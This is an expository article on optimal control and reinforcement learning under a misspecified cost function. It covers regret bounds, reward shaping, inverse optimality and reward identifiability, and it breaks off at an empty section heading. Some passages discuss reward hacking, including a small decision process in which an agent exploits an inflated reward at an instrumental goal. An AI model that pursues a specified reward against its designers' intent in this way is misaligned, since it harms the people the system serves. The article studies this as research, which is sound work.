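# Optimal control with the wrong cost function: which guarantees survive

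## The specified cost, the true cost and what a guarantee says

Optimal control is the branch of engineering mathematics concerned with steering a system over time at the lowest total cost. An engineer describes how the system moves, writes a cost function that assigns a number to every combination of situation and action, and computes a rule for acting that minimises the sum of those numbers. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, addresses the same problem when nobody has a full description of the system, so a program must learn by trial and error. Its researchers usually speak of maximising a reward, which is a cost with its sign reversed.

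Researchers in both fields have proved that such rules minimize the cost function, that the system will settle down, and that an engineer can design the part that interprets the sensors separately from the part that acts. These proofs take the cost function as given, but engineers often choose a stand-in because it is easy to compute with or measure. It is then not obvious how useful the theorems are to someone who wanted to minimize something slightly different.

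### States, policies and value functions

A heated room illustrates the vocabulary. The state is what one needs to know about the system now to predict what it will do next. Here it is x, the room's temperature minus 20 °C. The input (in reinforcement learning, the action) is what the controller can set, here u, the heater's power minus its steady level. A policy is a rule that chooses the input based on the state, or on past observations if the sensors do not reveal the whole state. Control engineers call the policy a controller, and the system and controller together the closed loop.

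The total cost over an unlimited future can be infinite. One common remedy is discounting, which multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The other is to compare policies by their average cost per step.

The value function V gives the lowest total future cost attainable from each state. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the lowest cost from a state equals the cost of the best next action plus the lowest cost from the state that action leads to. The equation is useful because it reduces a choice among endless sequences of actions to a choice of one action at a time.

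In symbols the equation is simplest for a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a cost function, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, where nothing that happened earlier matters. With ĉ for the cost function that the designer supplies (the reason for the hat will appear shortly), the Bellman equation is

V(s) = minₐ [ ĉ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

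with the sum running over all next states s′. A policy that takes a minimising action in every state is optimal.

The other standard case is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), where the state and input are vectors, the system is linear and the cost is quadratic:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ,  ĉ(x, u) = xᵀQx + uᵀRu.

Here w is random noise with mean zero. The weight matrices Q and R express what *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization* (2016) describes as a trade-off between control performance, meaning a small x, and control effort, meaning a small u. Leave the noise out for a moment and try a quadratic value function, V(x) = xᵀPx. The Bellman equation without discounting becomes

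xᵀPx = minᵤ [ xᵀQx + uᵀRu + (Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu) ].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives a linear policy, u = −Kx, with K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. Putting that back into the equation leaves a condition on P alone, the Riccati equation:

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

Under mild conditions it has one solution that serves as a value function. Noise increases the cost but does not change K, provided we now minimise the average cost per step.

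Suppose the room's insulation is perfect, so that a deviation persists until the heater corrects it (A = B = 1), and take Q = R = 1. The Riccati equation reduces to P² = P + 1, which gives P ≈ 1.62 and K ≈ 0.62, so the thermostat removes about 62% of the deviation at each step. If energy is more expensive and R = 4, K falls to about 0.39 and the room returns to 20 °C more slowly.

### Two costs and the gap between them

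That thermostat treats a degree too cold and a degree too warm alike. Suppose the people in the room mind cold four times as much as heat. The specified cost ĉ is the one the controller minimises, here x² + u². The true cost c expresses what the designer wants, here 4x² + u² when the room is too cold and x² + u² when it is too warm. Cost misspecification is any difference between the two.

Regret measures the damage. It is the true cost of the policy in use minus the true cost of the best available policy. Writing J(π; c) for the total or average cost c that a policy π runs up, and π̂ for the policy that minimises ĉ,

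regret = J(π̂; c) − min over π of J(π; c).

Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the temperature under the LQR thermostat has a standard deviation of 1 °C. A simple alternative uses the same K but has a target of 20.55 °C, the best target for people with these tastes. It uses the heater no more than the original, since a perfectly insulated room needs no extra heat to stay half a degree warmer. The average costs per step are as follows.

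| Thermostat | Specified cost ĉ | True cost c |
|---|---|---|
| aims at 20 °C (LQR) | 1.38 | 2.88 |
| aims at 20.55 °C | 1.68 | 2.26 |

By the specified cost the LQR thermostat is the better of the two, and in fact no policy whatever beats it. By the true cost it is clearly worse, with a regret of a little over 0.6 per step at least. (At least, because some third policy, perhaps one that reacts harder to cold than to warmth, may do better still.)

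The loss here is moderate, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a three-state Markov decision process in which it can be severe. The states form a loop: a common state with reward 0, an "instrumental goal" with reward −1, and a "terminal goal" with a large reward M. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε. From the instrumental goal, the agent can stay or move to the terminal goal, which leads back to the common state. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the specified reward is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it is M/20, or 5, instead of −1. This kind of error can arise when the reward is learned from people's choices and people value a state for what it leads to. Under the specified reward, staying at the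 instrumental goal forever earns 5 per step, while the round trip earns about 1.03. The policy that is optimal for the specified reward therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest that any policy can get.

In adaptive control, where the controller learns the system while running it, regret usually means a running total of excess cost. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026) defines it as the sum over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu minus the best attainable average. Both terms use the same Q and R, so this regret doesn't measure the loss from specifying the wrong cost. A thermostat could bring its average regret down to zero and still lose 0.6 per step under the occupants' true cost.

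### What the guarantees promise

An optimality theorem guarantees that J(π̂; ĉ) ≤ J(π; ĉ) for every policy π in the class it covers. Both sides use the specified cost ĉ, so bounding regret under the true cost c requires a further assumption about how far c and ĉ can differ.

Stability is a property of the system's motion, and its definition doesn't involve a cost function. Without noise, the LQR closed loop is stable if x converges to zero from any starting point, which happens exactly when every eigenvalue of A − BK has magnitude below 1. In the room, the single eigenvalue is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, so each deviation shrinks to 38% of its size in one step. The usual proof of stability does involve a cost, because it uses the value function as an energy-like quantity that decreases along every motion, and ĉ also determines which K the engineer gets. Changing ĉ can therefore affect whether the theorem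 applies, but it doesn't change the definition of stability. Stability also doesn't ensure comfort. With noise, the temperature fluctuates around 20 °C, and the occupants would be better off if it fluctuated around 20.55 °C, though the closed loop is equally stable in both cases.

When the sensors give only noisy, partial measurements, the engineer needs a state estimator as well as a controller. For a linear system with Gaussian noise and quadratic cost (the LQG problem), the engineer can compute the best estimator without using Q and R, and compute K without using the noise statistics. The controller then acts on the estimate as if it were the true state, which is known as certainty equivalence. By the separation theorem, this design is optimal for the specified cost, though the estimator would be the same under any Q and R.

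### A wrong cost is not a wrong model

Cost misspecification is easy to confuse with other causes of poor control. The model may be wrong, for example because an open window means that A is no longer 1. The value function may be only approximate, because it is stored on a coarse grid or in a neural network, and the actions computed from the Bellman equation are then poor even when the model is right. Or the minimisation may fail, because the solver stops early or the heater cannot deliver the required power. In all of these cases the controller does worse than it could on the specified cost, so an engineer who logs ĉ on the real system may notice the problem. When only the specified cost is wrong, the logged ĉ can match the prediction exactly even though the occupants are cold.

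Most of the literature on robustness, which asks how well a controller works when the designer's assumptions fail, deals with wrong models. *Characterizing Robustness in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is a careful example. It writes the true dynamics as f = f̂ + r, where f̂ is the model and r its error, and compares the controller that is optimal for f̂ with the one that is optimal for f. Each controller comes from solving a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time form of the Bellman equation, with the same running cost l. The paper gives a limit on the size of r below which the controller from the model still stabilises the real system, and bounds the extra cost, measured in l, that r causes. Its analysis has an error term for the dynamics but none for l, so the bounds can't be extended to a misspecified cost just by reinterpreting the symbols.

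Work since at least 2018 has studied errors in the dynamics while taking the cost as correct. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, ask whether a policy that is optimal for a slightly wrong transition law becomes optimal for the right one as the error shrinks, using the same discounted cost throughout. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, assume the cost matrices Q and R are known but allow errors of at most ε in the dynamics matrices A and B. They prove that, for small enough ε, the excess cost is at most a constant times ε². In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026), "misspecification" likewise refers to a class of models that does not contain the true dynamics.

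There are exceptions. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024), a survey, notes that the optimal cost depends on the stage cost as well as the prior, the transition law and the measurement channel, and points to robustness results for incorrect cost functions. *Robustness of Stochastic Optimal Control for Controlled Regime-Switching Diffusions with Incorrect Models* (Pradhan and Rathia, 2025) treats the true model as a pair (X, c) of dynamics and running cost, approximates it by pairs (Xₙ, cₙ), and measures the loss under the true c, which is regret in the sense used here. It proves that this regret vanishes as the approximate pairs converge to the true one, under conditions that include a common bound on all the costs. The result is reassuring for a designer who keeps bringing the specified cost closer to the true one, but less helpful for someone with one fixed ĉ, because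 convergence does not determine how large the loss is when ĉ is a given distance from c.

The two kinds of error are not always separate, because an engineer who is wrong about the system may choose the wrong cost as a result. Fisher and Annaswamy point out that most work on adaptive LQR fixes Q and R in advance, whereas engineers in practice choose them based on the plant as well as the objectives and constraints. In their example, an actuator (the part that carries out the input) is damaged, and an engineer who knew this would have chosen R to penalise its use. Better identification of B would therefore help to correct the cost.

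### Setting or goal

How much any of this matters depends on what one takes a cost function to be. *On cost design in applications of optimal control* (Jouini and Rantzer, 2021) describes the traditional view in control, that the cost function is "a set of tuning knobs" for trading control effort against the speed at which errors decay. In the usual routine, described in *Multi-Objective Design of State Feedback Controllers Using Reinforced Quantum-Behaved Particle Swarm Optimization* (2016), an expert sets Q and R by intuition, looks at the result, and adjusts them until the performance is satisfactory. In a recent example, *FPGA-based LQG controller and hardware-in-the-loop simulator implementation for nanomechanical systems* (2026), the default Q weights the states by their mechanical energy and the user may set R freely. The energy weighting saves the user some manual tuning, and using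 it doesn't require believing that mechanical energy is what the experimenter ultimately cares about.

On this view, Q and R can be badly set but can hardly be called wrong, and engineers sometimes write down a cost they know to be false because the resulting controller behaves better. The true cost is in the checks the engineer makes afterwards, such as how fast the output rises and how far it overshoots. *Multi-objective LQR with Optimum Weight Selection to Design FOPID Controllers* (2016) points out that every choice of Q and R yields a gain with the lowest cost for those weights, which does not necessarily mean good performance over time. Optimality is then mostly a convenient way to generate candidate controllers, and stability is the guarantee the engineer relies on while adjusting the weights.

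Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, treat a cost function as a statement of the goal. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) represent the designer's preferences over outcomes with a true reward r*, while the agent maximises a specified reward r̂ that only approximates r*. They assume that the agent has learned the environment and maximises r̂ exactly, so any failure comes from the objective rather than from modelling errors or weak optimisation.

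They also assume that, given r*, the specified reward is statistically independent of the environment. This differs from control practice, where Fisher and Annaswamy's engineer violates the assumption by choosing R to suit the plant, as does anyone who watches the closed loop and then changes Q. The alignment researchers grant that designers can typically modify an objective to cure the cases of reward hacking (high specified reward from behaviour that nobody wanted) in the earlier literature, but they are concerned with an objective that stays fixed. The engineer can therefore be relaxed about misspecification only if somebody can observe the behaviour and adjust the cost before the damage is serious. A thermostat easily meets this condition. For a system that does not, the designer has to rely on what can be proved about ĉ in advance.

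## Different cost functions that give the same optimal policy

Some errors in the specified cost ĉ do no harm, and a designer can prove this before running anything. If ĉ is the true cost c multiplied by 7, every policy's total cost is seven times larger, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If ĉ adds a constant b to every step of a task that never ends, every policy's total rises by b/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and the ranking again stays the same. This can fail if the task ends. For example, if a robot stops incurring costs when it reaches a door, a higher cost per step gives it a reason to get there sooner. In the first two cases, optimizing ĉ gives zero regret under c, however much the two costs differ numerically.

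### Potential-based shaping

A harmless error can also vary from state to state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, take any function Φ of the state, which they call a potential, and add the change in it to each step. They work with rewards, but for costs the formula is the same:

ĉ(s, a, s′) = c(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the additions over N steps, with discounting, come to

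[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials between Φ(s₀) and Φ(s_N) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. If Φ is bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) vanishes as N grows. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't affect. So J(π; ĉ) = J(π; c) − E[Φ(s₀)] for every policy π, whatever the transition probabilities. Adding a constant b to the cost is the special case Φ = −b/(1 − γ).

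In the three-state loop of Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, the error in the specified reward is not a potential difference. The specified reward gave the agent 6 too much for every step at the instrumental goal. Without discounting, a potential of 6 there would add 6 on arrival, subtract 6 on departure and add nothing for staying, so the agent would have no reason to stay. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to extra rewards that are not potential differences.

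*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any addition to the reward other than potential-based shaping can make the optimal policy suboptimal in some decision process. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that partial knowledge of the system often doesn't make other additions safe. If the designer knows only that certain transitions are impossible, potential-based shaping is still the only addition that is always safe, provided that wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them.

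### The same changes in LQR

For linear systems, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, use a slightly more general quadratic cost, with a cross term between state and input:

ĉ(x, u) = xᵀQx + 2uᵀSx + uᵀRu.

They list changes that leave the optimal gain K alone. One can multiply the cost by a positive number, or add either of the terms

(Ax + Bu)ᵀP₂(Ax + Bu) − xᵀP₂x  and  (u + Kx)ᵀP₁(u + Kx).

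Here P₁ and P₂ are any symmetric matrices for which P₁ + BᵀP₂B + R + BᵀPB stays positive definite, so that the problem still has a minimum. The P₂ term is potential-based shaping with Φ(x) = xᵀP₂x and no discounting. In the heated room, P₂ = 1 turns x² + u² into (x + u)² + u², which penalizes the temperature error at the end of each step instead of the beginning. The thermostat still removes about 62% of the deviation. The P₁ term penalizes departures from the optimal policy and is zero under that policy.

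Without discounting, the telescoping sum leaves a remainder Φ(x_N), which vanishes only if the state goes to zero. Zanon and Bemporad give the example of the system xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + uₜ with cost u². The optimal policy is to do nothing while x doubles at every step, so convergence must be required separately to get the stabilising gain K = 1.5. Adding (2x + u)² − x² gives the cost 3x² + 4xu + 2u², for which K = 1.5 is optimal without that requirement, because doing nothing now has infinite cost. Among policies that bring x to zero, the two costs give the same ranking.

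### Kalman's inverse problem

Many costs lead to one policy, so it is natural to ask the question backwards: given a linear controller, is there any quadratic cost for which it is optimal? As Karafyllis, Vokos and Krstic (2024), in *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System*, recount, Rudolf Kalman asked this about stabilising controllers in 1964, and the answer was no, not always. Li, Yao and Hu (2018), in *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem*, describe his setting: continuous time, a single input, R = 1 and no cross term. His test is the return-difference condition. For a stabilising gain K it requires

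|1 + K(iωI − A)⁻¹B| ≥ 1 at every frequency ω.

K(iωI − A)⁻¹B is the factor by which a sine wave of frequency ω is multiplied on one trip around the loop, from the input through the system and back through the controller, before the controller subtracts it. The condition also has consequences for the gain and phase margins, which measure robustness.

A cart on a frictionless track makes the condition concrete. Its state is position and velocity, its input is a force, and the controller applies −k₁ × position − k₂ × velocity. Any positive k₁ and k₂ stabilise it. Working out the absolute value gives

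|1 + K(iωI − A)⁻¹B|² = 1 + (k₂² − 2k₁)/ω² + k₁²/ω⁴,

which is at least 1 at every frequency exactly when k₂² ≥ 2k₁. The controller with k₁ = k₂ = 1 therefore fails. It brings the cart home, overshooting by about 16% on the way, but it is not optimal for any cost of Kalman's form. The weights that would produce a given gain are k₁² on position and k₂² − 2k₁ on velocity, so here the velocity weight would have to be −1. The designer would have to want speed for its own sake.

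According to Li and colleagues, Jameson and Kreindler found in 1973 that, with several inputs, a suitable symmetric P exists if and only if KB is symmetric and has the same rank as K. This condition doesn't ensure an acceptable Q. The cart's gain of (1, 1) meets it but still needs the negative weight. *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* states a separate criterion for discrete-time systems with a single input. In the room example, without a cross term, K = P/(R + P), which lies between 0 and 1, but any K between 0 and 2 stabilises the temperature. A thermostat with K = 1.5 overcorrects, so the room alternates between too warm and too cold. This control is stable but not optimal for any cost Qx² + Ru².

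### With cross terms, every stabilising controller is optimal

Zanon and Bemporad prove that this restriction no longer applies when S can be nonzero. Every stabilising linear gain is then optimal for some positive-definite quadratic cost (one that is positive unless x and u are both zero). Their construction applies to the overcorrecting thermostat as follows.

1. Write the input as u = −1.5x + v, so that v is the departure from the given controller. The room now follows xₜ₊₁ = −0.5xₜ + vₜ, and we want a cost for which v = 0 is optimal.
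2. Choose any positive weight on x², say 1, and find the total cost of leaving v at zero. It is P̄x², where P̄ = 1 + 0.25P̄, so P̄ = 4/3.
3. Choose the cross term that removes any incentive to use v. This is S̄ = −P̄ × (−0.5) = 2/3.
4. Choose a weight on v² above S̄² = 4/9, which keeps the cost positive definite. Take 1. The cost is x² + (4/3)xv + v².
5. Substitute v = u + 1.5x to get ĉ = 5.25x² + 4.33xu + u².

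The Riccati equation for this cost has the solution P = 4/3 and K = 1.5, as intended. But one can also write the cost as

ĉ = (7/3)(u + 1.5x)² − (4/3)[(x + u)² − x²].

The bracket is a potential difference, so over a whole run that brings x to zero, it contributes only a constant that depends on the starting temperature. The rest of the cost simply penalizes any departure from the controller u = −1.5x, and adding the potential difference makes the total positive definite. Zanon and Bemporad's alternative proof of the theorem uses this construction in the general case.

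The thermostat is thus optimal for a positive-definite quadratic cost. Under the original cost, x² + u², its total cost is about 2.7 times that of the LQR thermostat when the room starts away from 20 °C and there is no noise. An engineer who is told that a linear controller is optimal for some positive-definite quadratic cost can conclude only that the controller is stable.

A controller that is optimal for a positive-definite cost is stabilising. Zanon and Bemporad consider the system xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + 0.1uₜ with the destabilising rule u = 2x. The cost (u − 2x)² is zero when the rule is followed, so the Riccati equation has a solution that reproduces the rule. The matching procedure may return a positive-definite cost, but the optimal controller for that cost is the stabilising u ≈ 0.09x. Cross terms between state and input also matter in larger examples. In a four-state model with the stabilising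 gain (4, 2, 0.15, 1.6), Zanon and Bemporad found no matching cost with the cross-term weight S set to zero, but found one when they allowed S to vary.

Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that every policy for a decision process is optimal under a constant reward. Ruling out constant rewards doesn't help much, because a reward of 1 for doing what a given policy does and 0 for anything else makes that policy the only optimal one.

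### Inverse optimality for nonlinear systems

Karafyllis and colleagues call finding the optimal feedback for a given cost "essentially unsolvable" for nonlinear systems with more than a few states. Inverse-optimal design avoids this problem by working backwards. It starts from a control Lyapunov function, an energy-like function V of the state that some input can always make decrease, and uses V to construct both a stabilising controller and a cost that the controller minimises.

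Krstić and Bhan (2026), in *Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers*, give the designer part of the choice back. The designer picks a convex penalty ρ(|u|) on the input and starts from a stabilising controller u₀. One computes s − ρ(s)/ρ′(s), inverts that function, and applies the inverse to the size of u₀. Take the system ẋ = u with u₀ = −x and V = x²/2. A quadratic penalty doubles the controller to u = −2x, which minimises the integral of x² + u²/4. A fourth-power penalty gives u = −(4/3)x, which minimises the integral of

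x² + 27u⁴/(256x²).

The designer chose only the fourth power; the rest of the cost follows from the formula, including a weight on the input that grows without limit as x approaches zero. Krstić and Bhan call the result "half-direct-optimal". They also show that if a neural network approximates the inverted function with error ε, the excess cost (including a penalty on the final state) grows by at most a constant times ε² per unit of time, again measured by the cost that the construction produced.

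*Global Exponential and Inverse Optimal Stabilization of a 3D Nonholonomic Vehicle* (2026) derives a similar family for systems that stay still when the inputs are zero. Its proof adds and subtracts the rate of change of V inside the cost integral, then uses the convergence of V to zero. This argument is the telescoping sum in continuous time, and it proves optimality only among inputs that bring the system to rest at the target. For a designer whose true cost is fixed, these papers therefore guarantee stability but do not bound regret.

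### When equivalent costs come apart

So far the dynamics have been fixed and the optimiser has found the exact minimum. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward remain harmless when one needs more than the optimal policy in one fixed environment. Besides scaling and shaping, it covers redistribution, which changes the reward for individual next states but keeps its expected value for each state and action. It also covers softmax policies, which choose better actions more often but not always. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) contains the result on rankings.

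| Change to the reward | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies | Same softmax policy | Still harmless under new dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Potential-based shaping | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Redistribution over next states | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Any other change that keeps the optimal actions | yes | no | no | not in general |

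Redistribution is the clearest case of an error that is harmless until the dynamics change. Suppose that switching on a heater warms the room half the time and otherwise does nothing, and that the specified reward is 10 too high when the room warms and 10 too low when it doesn't. The errors average to zero. If better insulation raises the chance of warming to 60%, the reward for using the heater becomes 2 too high on average. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, a redistributed reward that was harmless before can have any expected value. A reward learned in a simulator may therefore be useless for the real system.

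Shaping preserves the optimal policy when the dynamics change only if the shaping term is computed from the actual next state. Suppose an open window changes A from 1 to 0.9 in the room with shaped cost (x + u)² + u². An engineer who uses the measured next temperature in place of x + u gets K ≈ 0.54, the same as for x² + u². One who keeps the old formula, expanded as x² + 2xu + 2u², gets K ≈ 0.59. The discount factor in the shaping term must also match the optimiser's.

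Scaling the reward changes the policy when the optimiser is deliberately imprecise. A Boltzmann-rational policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × advantage), where the advantage is the action's value minus that of the best action, and β sets the precision. With two actions whose advantages differ by 1 and β = 1, the policy picks the better one 73% of the time. Tripling the reward raises this to 95%. Scaling also changes the policy in reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied behaviour, because the bonus doesn't scale with the original reward.

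Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal, but it can affect how good a policy the learner has if training stops early. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with a shaped reward makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates of the actions' values include the potential, so shaping amounts to a starting guess for those values.

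Skalse and colleagues add that in practice people often use reinforcement learning algorithms that aren't guaranteed to find the global optimum, so a designer may want ĉ to rank all policies correctly, which is a much stronger requirement than getting the best one right. Suppose three actions have true costs of 0, 1 and 100, and specified costs of 0, 100 and 1. The optimal action is the same, but an optimiser that picks the second-best action under the specified costs incurs a true cost of 100 instead of 1. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if they differ by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. Researchers have built distances between rewards that are zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies alike.

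The LQR problem shows when the ranking starts to matter. Zanon and Bemporad's algebra implies that, for any policy that brings the state to zero, the total cost is

x₀ᵀPx₀ + Σ (uₜ + Kxₜ)ᵀΓ(uₜ + Kxₜ), with Γ = R + BᵀPB.

With a single input, Γ is a positive number, so all quadratic costs with the same optimal gain K rank departures from it in the same order. With several inputs, Γ is a matrix, and costs with the same K can rank those departures differently. This difference affects the controller's behavior only when a constraint rules out the optimal input. In one example, three inputs control a state that must not exceed 0.7, and the desired controller would take it to 0.92. If Γ weights the inputs equally, the constrained controller lowers each by 0.73. If Γ puts a weight of 100 on the second input, that input hardly changes and the other two fall by 1.09.

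### What behaviour reveals about a reward

Because different rewards can produce the same behaviour, observing behaviour may not be enough to identify the reward. Skalse and colleagues call a reward partially identifiable when even unlimited data leave several candidates. An optimal policy shows which actions are best but almost nothing about how bad the others are. A Boltzmann-rational policy shows more, because the frequency of each mistake depends on how much reward it loses. It determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. Most kinds of data that Skalse and colleagues study are sufficient for computing an optimal policy in the same environment, though the remaining ambiguity can matter for other uses.

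Error-free comparisons between pairs of trajectories (records of a whole run) are an exception, because they reveal the order of the trajectories' values but not the gaps between them. Suppose one person values three trajectories at 0, 1 and 3, and another values them at 0, 2 and 3. Both give the same answer to every comparison, but the first should prefer an even chance of the best and the worst to the middle one for certain (1.5 against 1), while the second should prefer the middle one (2 against 1.5). Noisy comparisons can reveal more if people err more often when two trajectories are close in value, because the error rate then indicates how close they are.

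This depends on a correct model of how people err. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a wrong model is harmless if it would have produced the real data from an equivalent reward. For example, if a learning algorithm assumes β = 1 and the demonstrator's β is 3, the algorithm infers a reward three times too large, which has the same optimal policies as the true one.

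## How much is lost when the cost is wrong by a bounded amount

Few real errors are exact multiples or exact shaping terms. A designer can more plausibly claim that the specified cost ĉ(s, a) is within ε of the true cost c(s, a) for every state and action. That is enough to bound the regret, and the proof is short.

### The basic bound

Take any policy π. The two costs differ by at most ε at each step, and step t counts with weight γᵗ, so the policy's two totals differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). Now let π̂ be the policy that minimises ĉ and π* the one that minimises c. Adding and subtracting two terms splits the regret into three brackets:

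J(π̂; c) − J(π*; c) = [J(π̂; c) − J(π̂; ĉ)] + [J(π̂; ĉ) − J(π*; ĉ)] + [J(π*; ĉ) − J(π*; c)].

The first and last brackets each compare the two costs for a single policy, so neither can exceed ε/(1 − γ). The middle bracket compares two policies under the specified cost and can't be positive, because π̂ is optimal for ĉ. Therefore

regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

The proof uses the optimality theorem only to bound the middle bracket, and this requires only that π̂ does at least as well as π* under ĉ. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves the bound for any two policies that the specified reward ranks in that order. If the solver returns a policy whose cost under ĉ is δ above the minimum, the regret bound grows by δ. The argument doesn't depend on the dynamics. It also holds when the designer can choose only among linear controllers, with π* as the best linear controller. For average cost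 per step, the bound becomes 2ε.

No smaller constant would do. Suppose there is one state and two actions, with true costs 0 and 2ε, and suppose both specified costs are ε. Each is wrong by exactly ε. The optimiser is indifferent, and if it picks the second action every time, it loses 2ε/(1 − γ). The tie isn't essential: subtract a tiny amount from both costs of the second action, and the optimiser strictly prefers it while losing almost as much. (In smooth problems the loss is often of order ε² instead.)

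Adding a constant to the cost is harmless in a task that never ends, so only the variation in the error matters. If ĉ − c always lies between e₁ and e₂, the same three brackets give a regret of at most (e₂ − e₁)/(1 − γ). In the three-state loop of Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, the specified reward is 6 too high at the instrumental goal and correct elsewhere, so the regret is at most 6 per step, and its actual value is about 1.97.

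The factor 1/(1 − γ) in the bound is roughly the number of future steps that matter. Planning further ahead raises the bound, but total costs grow by the same factor. If single-step costs lie between 0 and 1, totals lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9 and 2 out of a possible 100 when γ = 0.99, which is 2% in both cases.

These percentages are relative to the full range of totals that costs between 0 and 1 could produce, and the available policies may cover only a small part of that range. In the three-state loop, single-step rewards run from −1 to 100, but the agent spends most of its time waiting for a transition, so the average rewards that policies can attain run only from −1 to about 0.97. An error of 6 is about 6% of the single-step range, but the resulting regret equals the entire range of attainable averages.

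The bound also requires a finite ε. In the heated room example, the true cost exceeds the specified cost by 3x² whenever the room is too cold. This difference is 3 at one degree below the target and 300 at ten degrees below, so no finite ε covers every state.

### Errors in the value function

Satinder Singh and Richard Yee proved a bound in 1994 that looks almost the same but applies to a much more damaging kind of error. If the cost function is correct but the controller picks its actions from an approximate value function that is wrong by at most ε in each state, the regret is at most 2γε/(1 − γ).

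At each step, the controller scores each action by its immediate cost plus γ times the approximate value of the next state, so each score is wrong by at most γε. The chosen action can therefore be worse than the best one by up to 2γε, even if every later action is optimal. But the controller uses the same approximate values at every later step, and can lose up to another 2γε each time. Adding up the discounted losses gives the bound.

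A small example attains the bound. In state s, the controller can stay at a cost of 1.98 or move at no cost to state t, where all further costs are zero. The correct value of both states is therefore 0. Let the discount factor γ be 0.99, and suppose the approximate values are −1 for s and +1 for t, so each is wrong by 1. Staying then scores 1.98 − 0.99 = 0.99, and leaving also scores 0.99. A controller that always breaks this tie by staying incurs a total discounted cost of 198.

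With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, the regret bound is 200 for an error in the cost and 198 for an error in the value function, but ε measures different things in the two bounds. An error of 1 in the cost of every step can change a total by 100, and the regret bound is twice that. An error of 1 in the value function changes a total by only 1. A fairer comparison sets the cost error to 1% of the range of single-step costs and the value error to 1% of the range of totals. The regret from the cost error is then at most 2% of the range of totals for any γ. The bound for the value error is 18% at γ = 0.9 and 198% at γ = 0.99, where it guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 100% of the range.

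A wrong cost also produces a wrong value function, which can be off by as much as ε/(1 − γ). Applying the one-decision argument to these values without considering where they came from would give a bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)², which is a hundred times too large at γ = 0.99. The errors are consistent with one another because the values all satisfy the Bellman equation for a single cost function ĉ. The values −1 and +1 in the example don't satisfy the Bellman equation for any cost close to the true one.

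### Why the raw difference misleads

The largest difference between ĉ and c gives a valid bound on regret, but the bound is often too loose to be useful. Suppose the designer adds potential-based shaping with a potential of 1,000 in some states and 0 in others. Single-step costs change by up to 1,000, and the bound allows a regret of up to 2,000/(1 − γ), while the actual regret is zero. Multiplying the cost by 7 also raises the bound while the regret stays at zero. A small difference, in turn, does not guarantee that two costs rank policies similarly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* gives the example of a reward multiplied by a tiny positive number and the same reward multiplied by the corresponding negative number. The two rewards are almost identical numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders.

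The optimal policy for ĉ is also optimal for every cost that differs from ĉ only by scaling or shaping, so the designer can tighten the bound by applying it to whichever of these costs is closest to c. Finding that cost is awkward, so researchers have instead looked for a distance between reward functions that ignores these harmless differences. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this distance has to be a pseudometric, meaning it can be zero between two functions that are not identical.

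### EPIC

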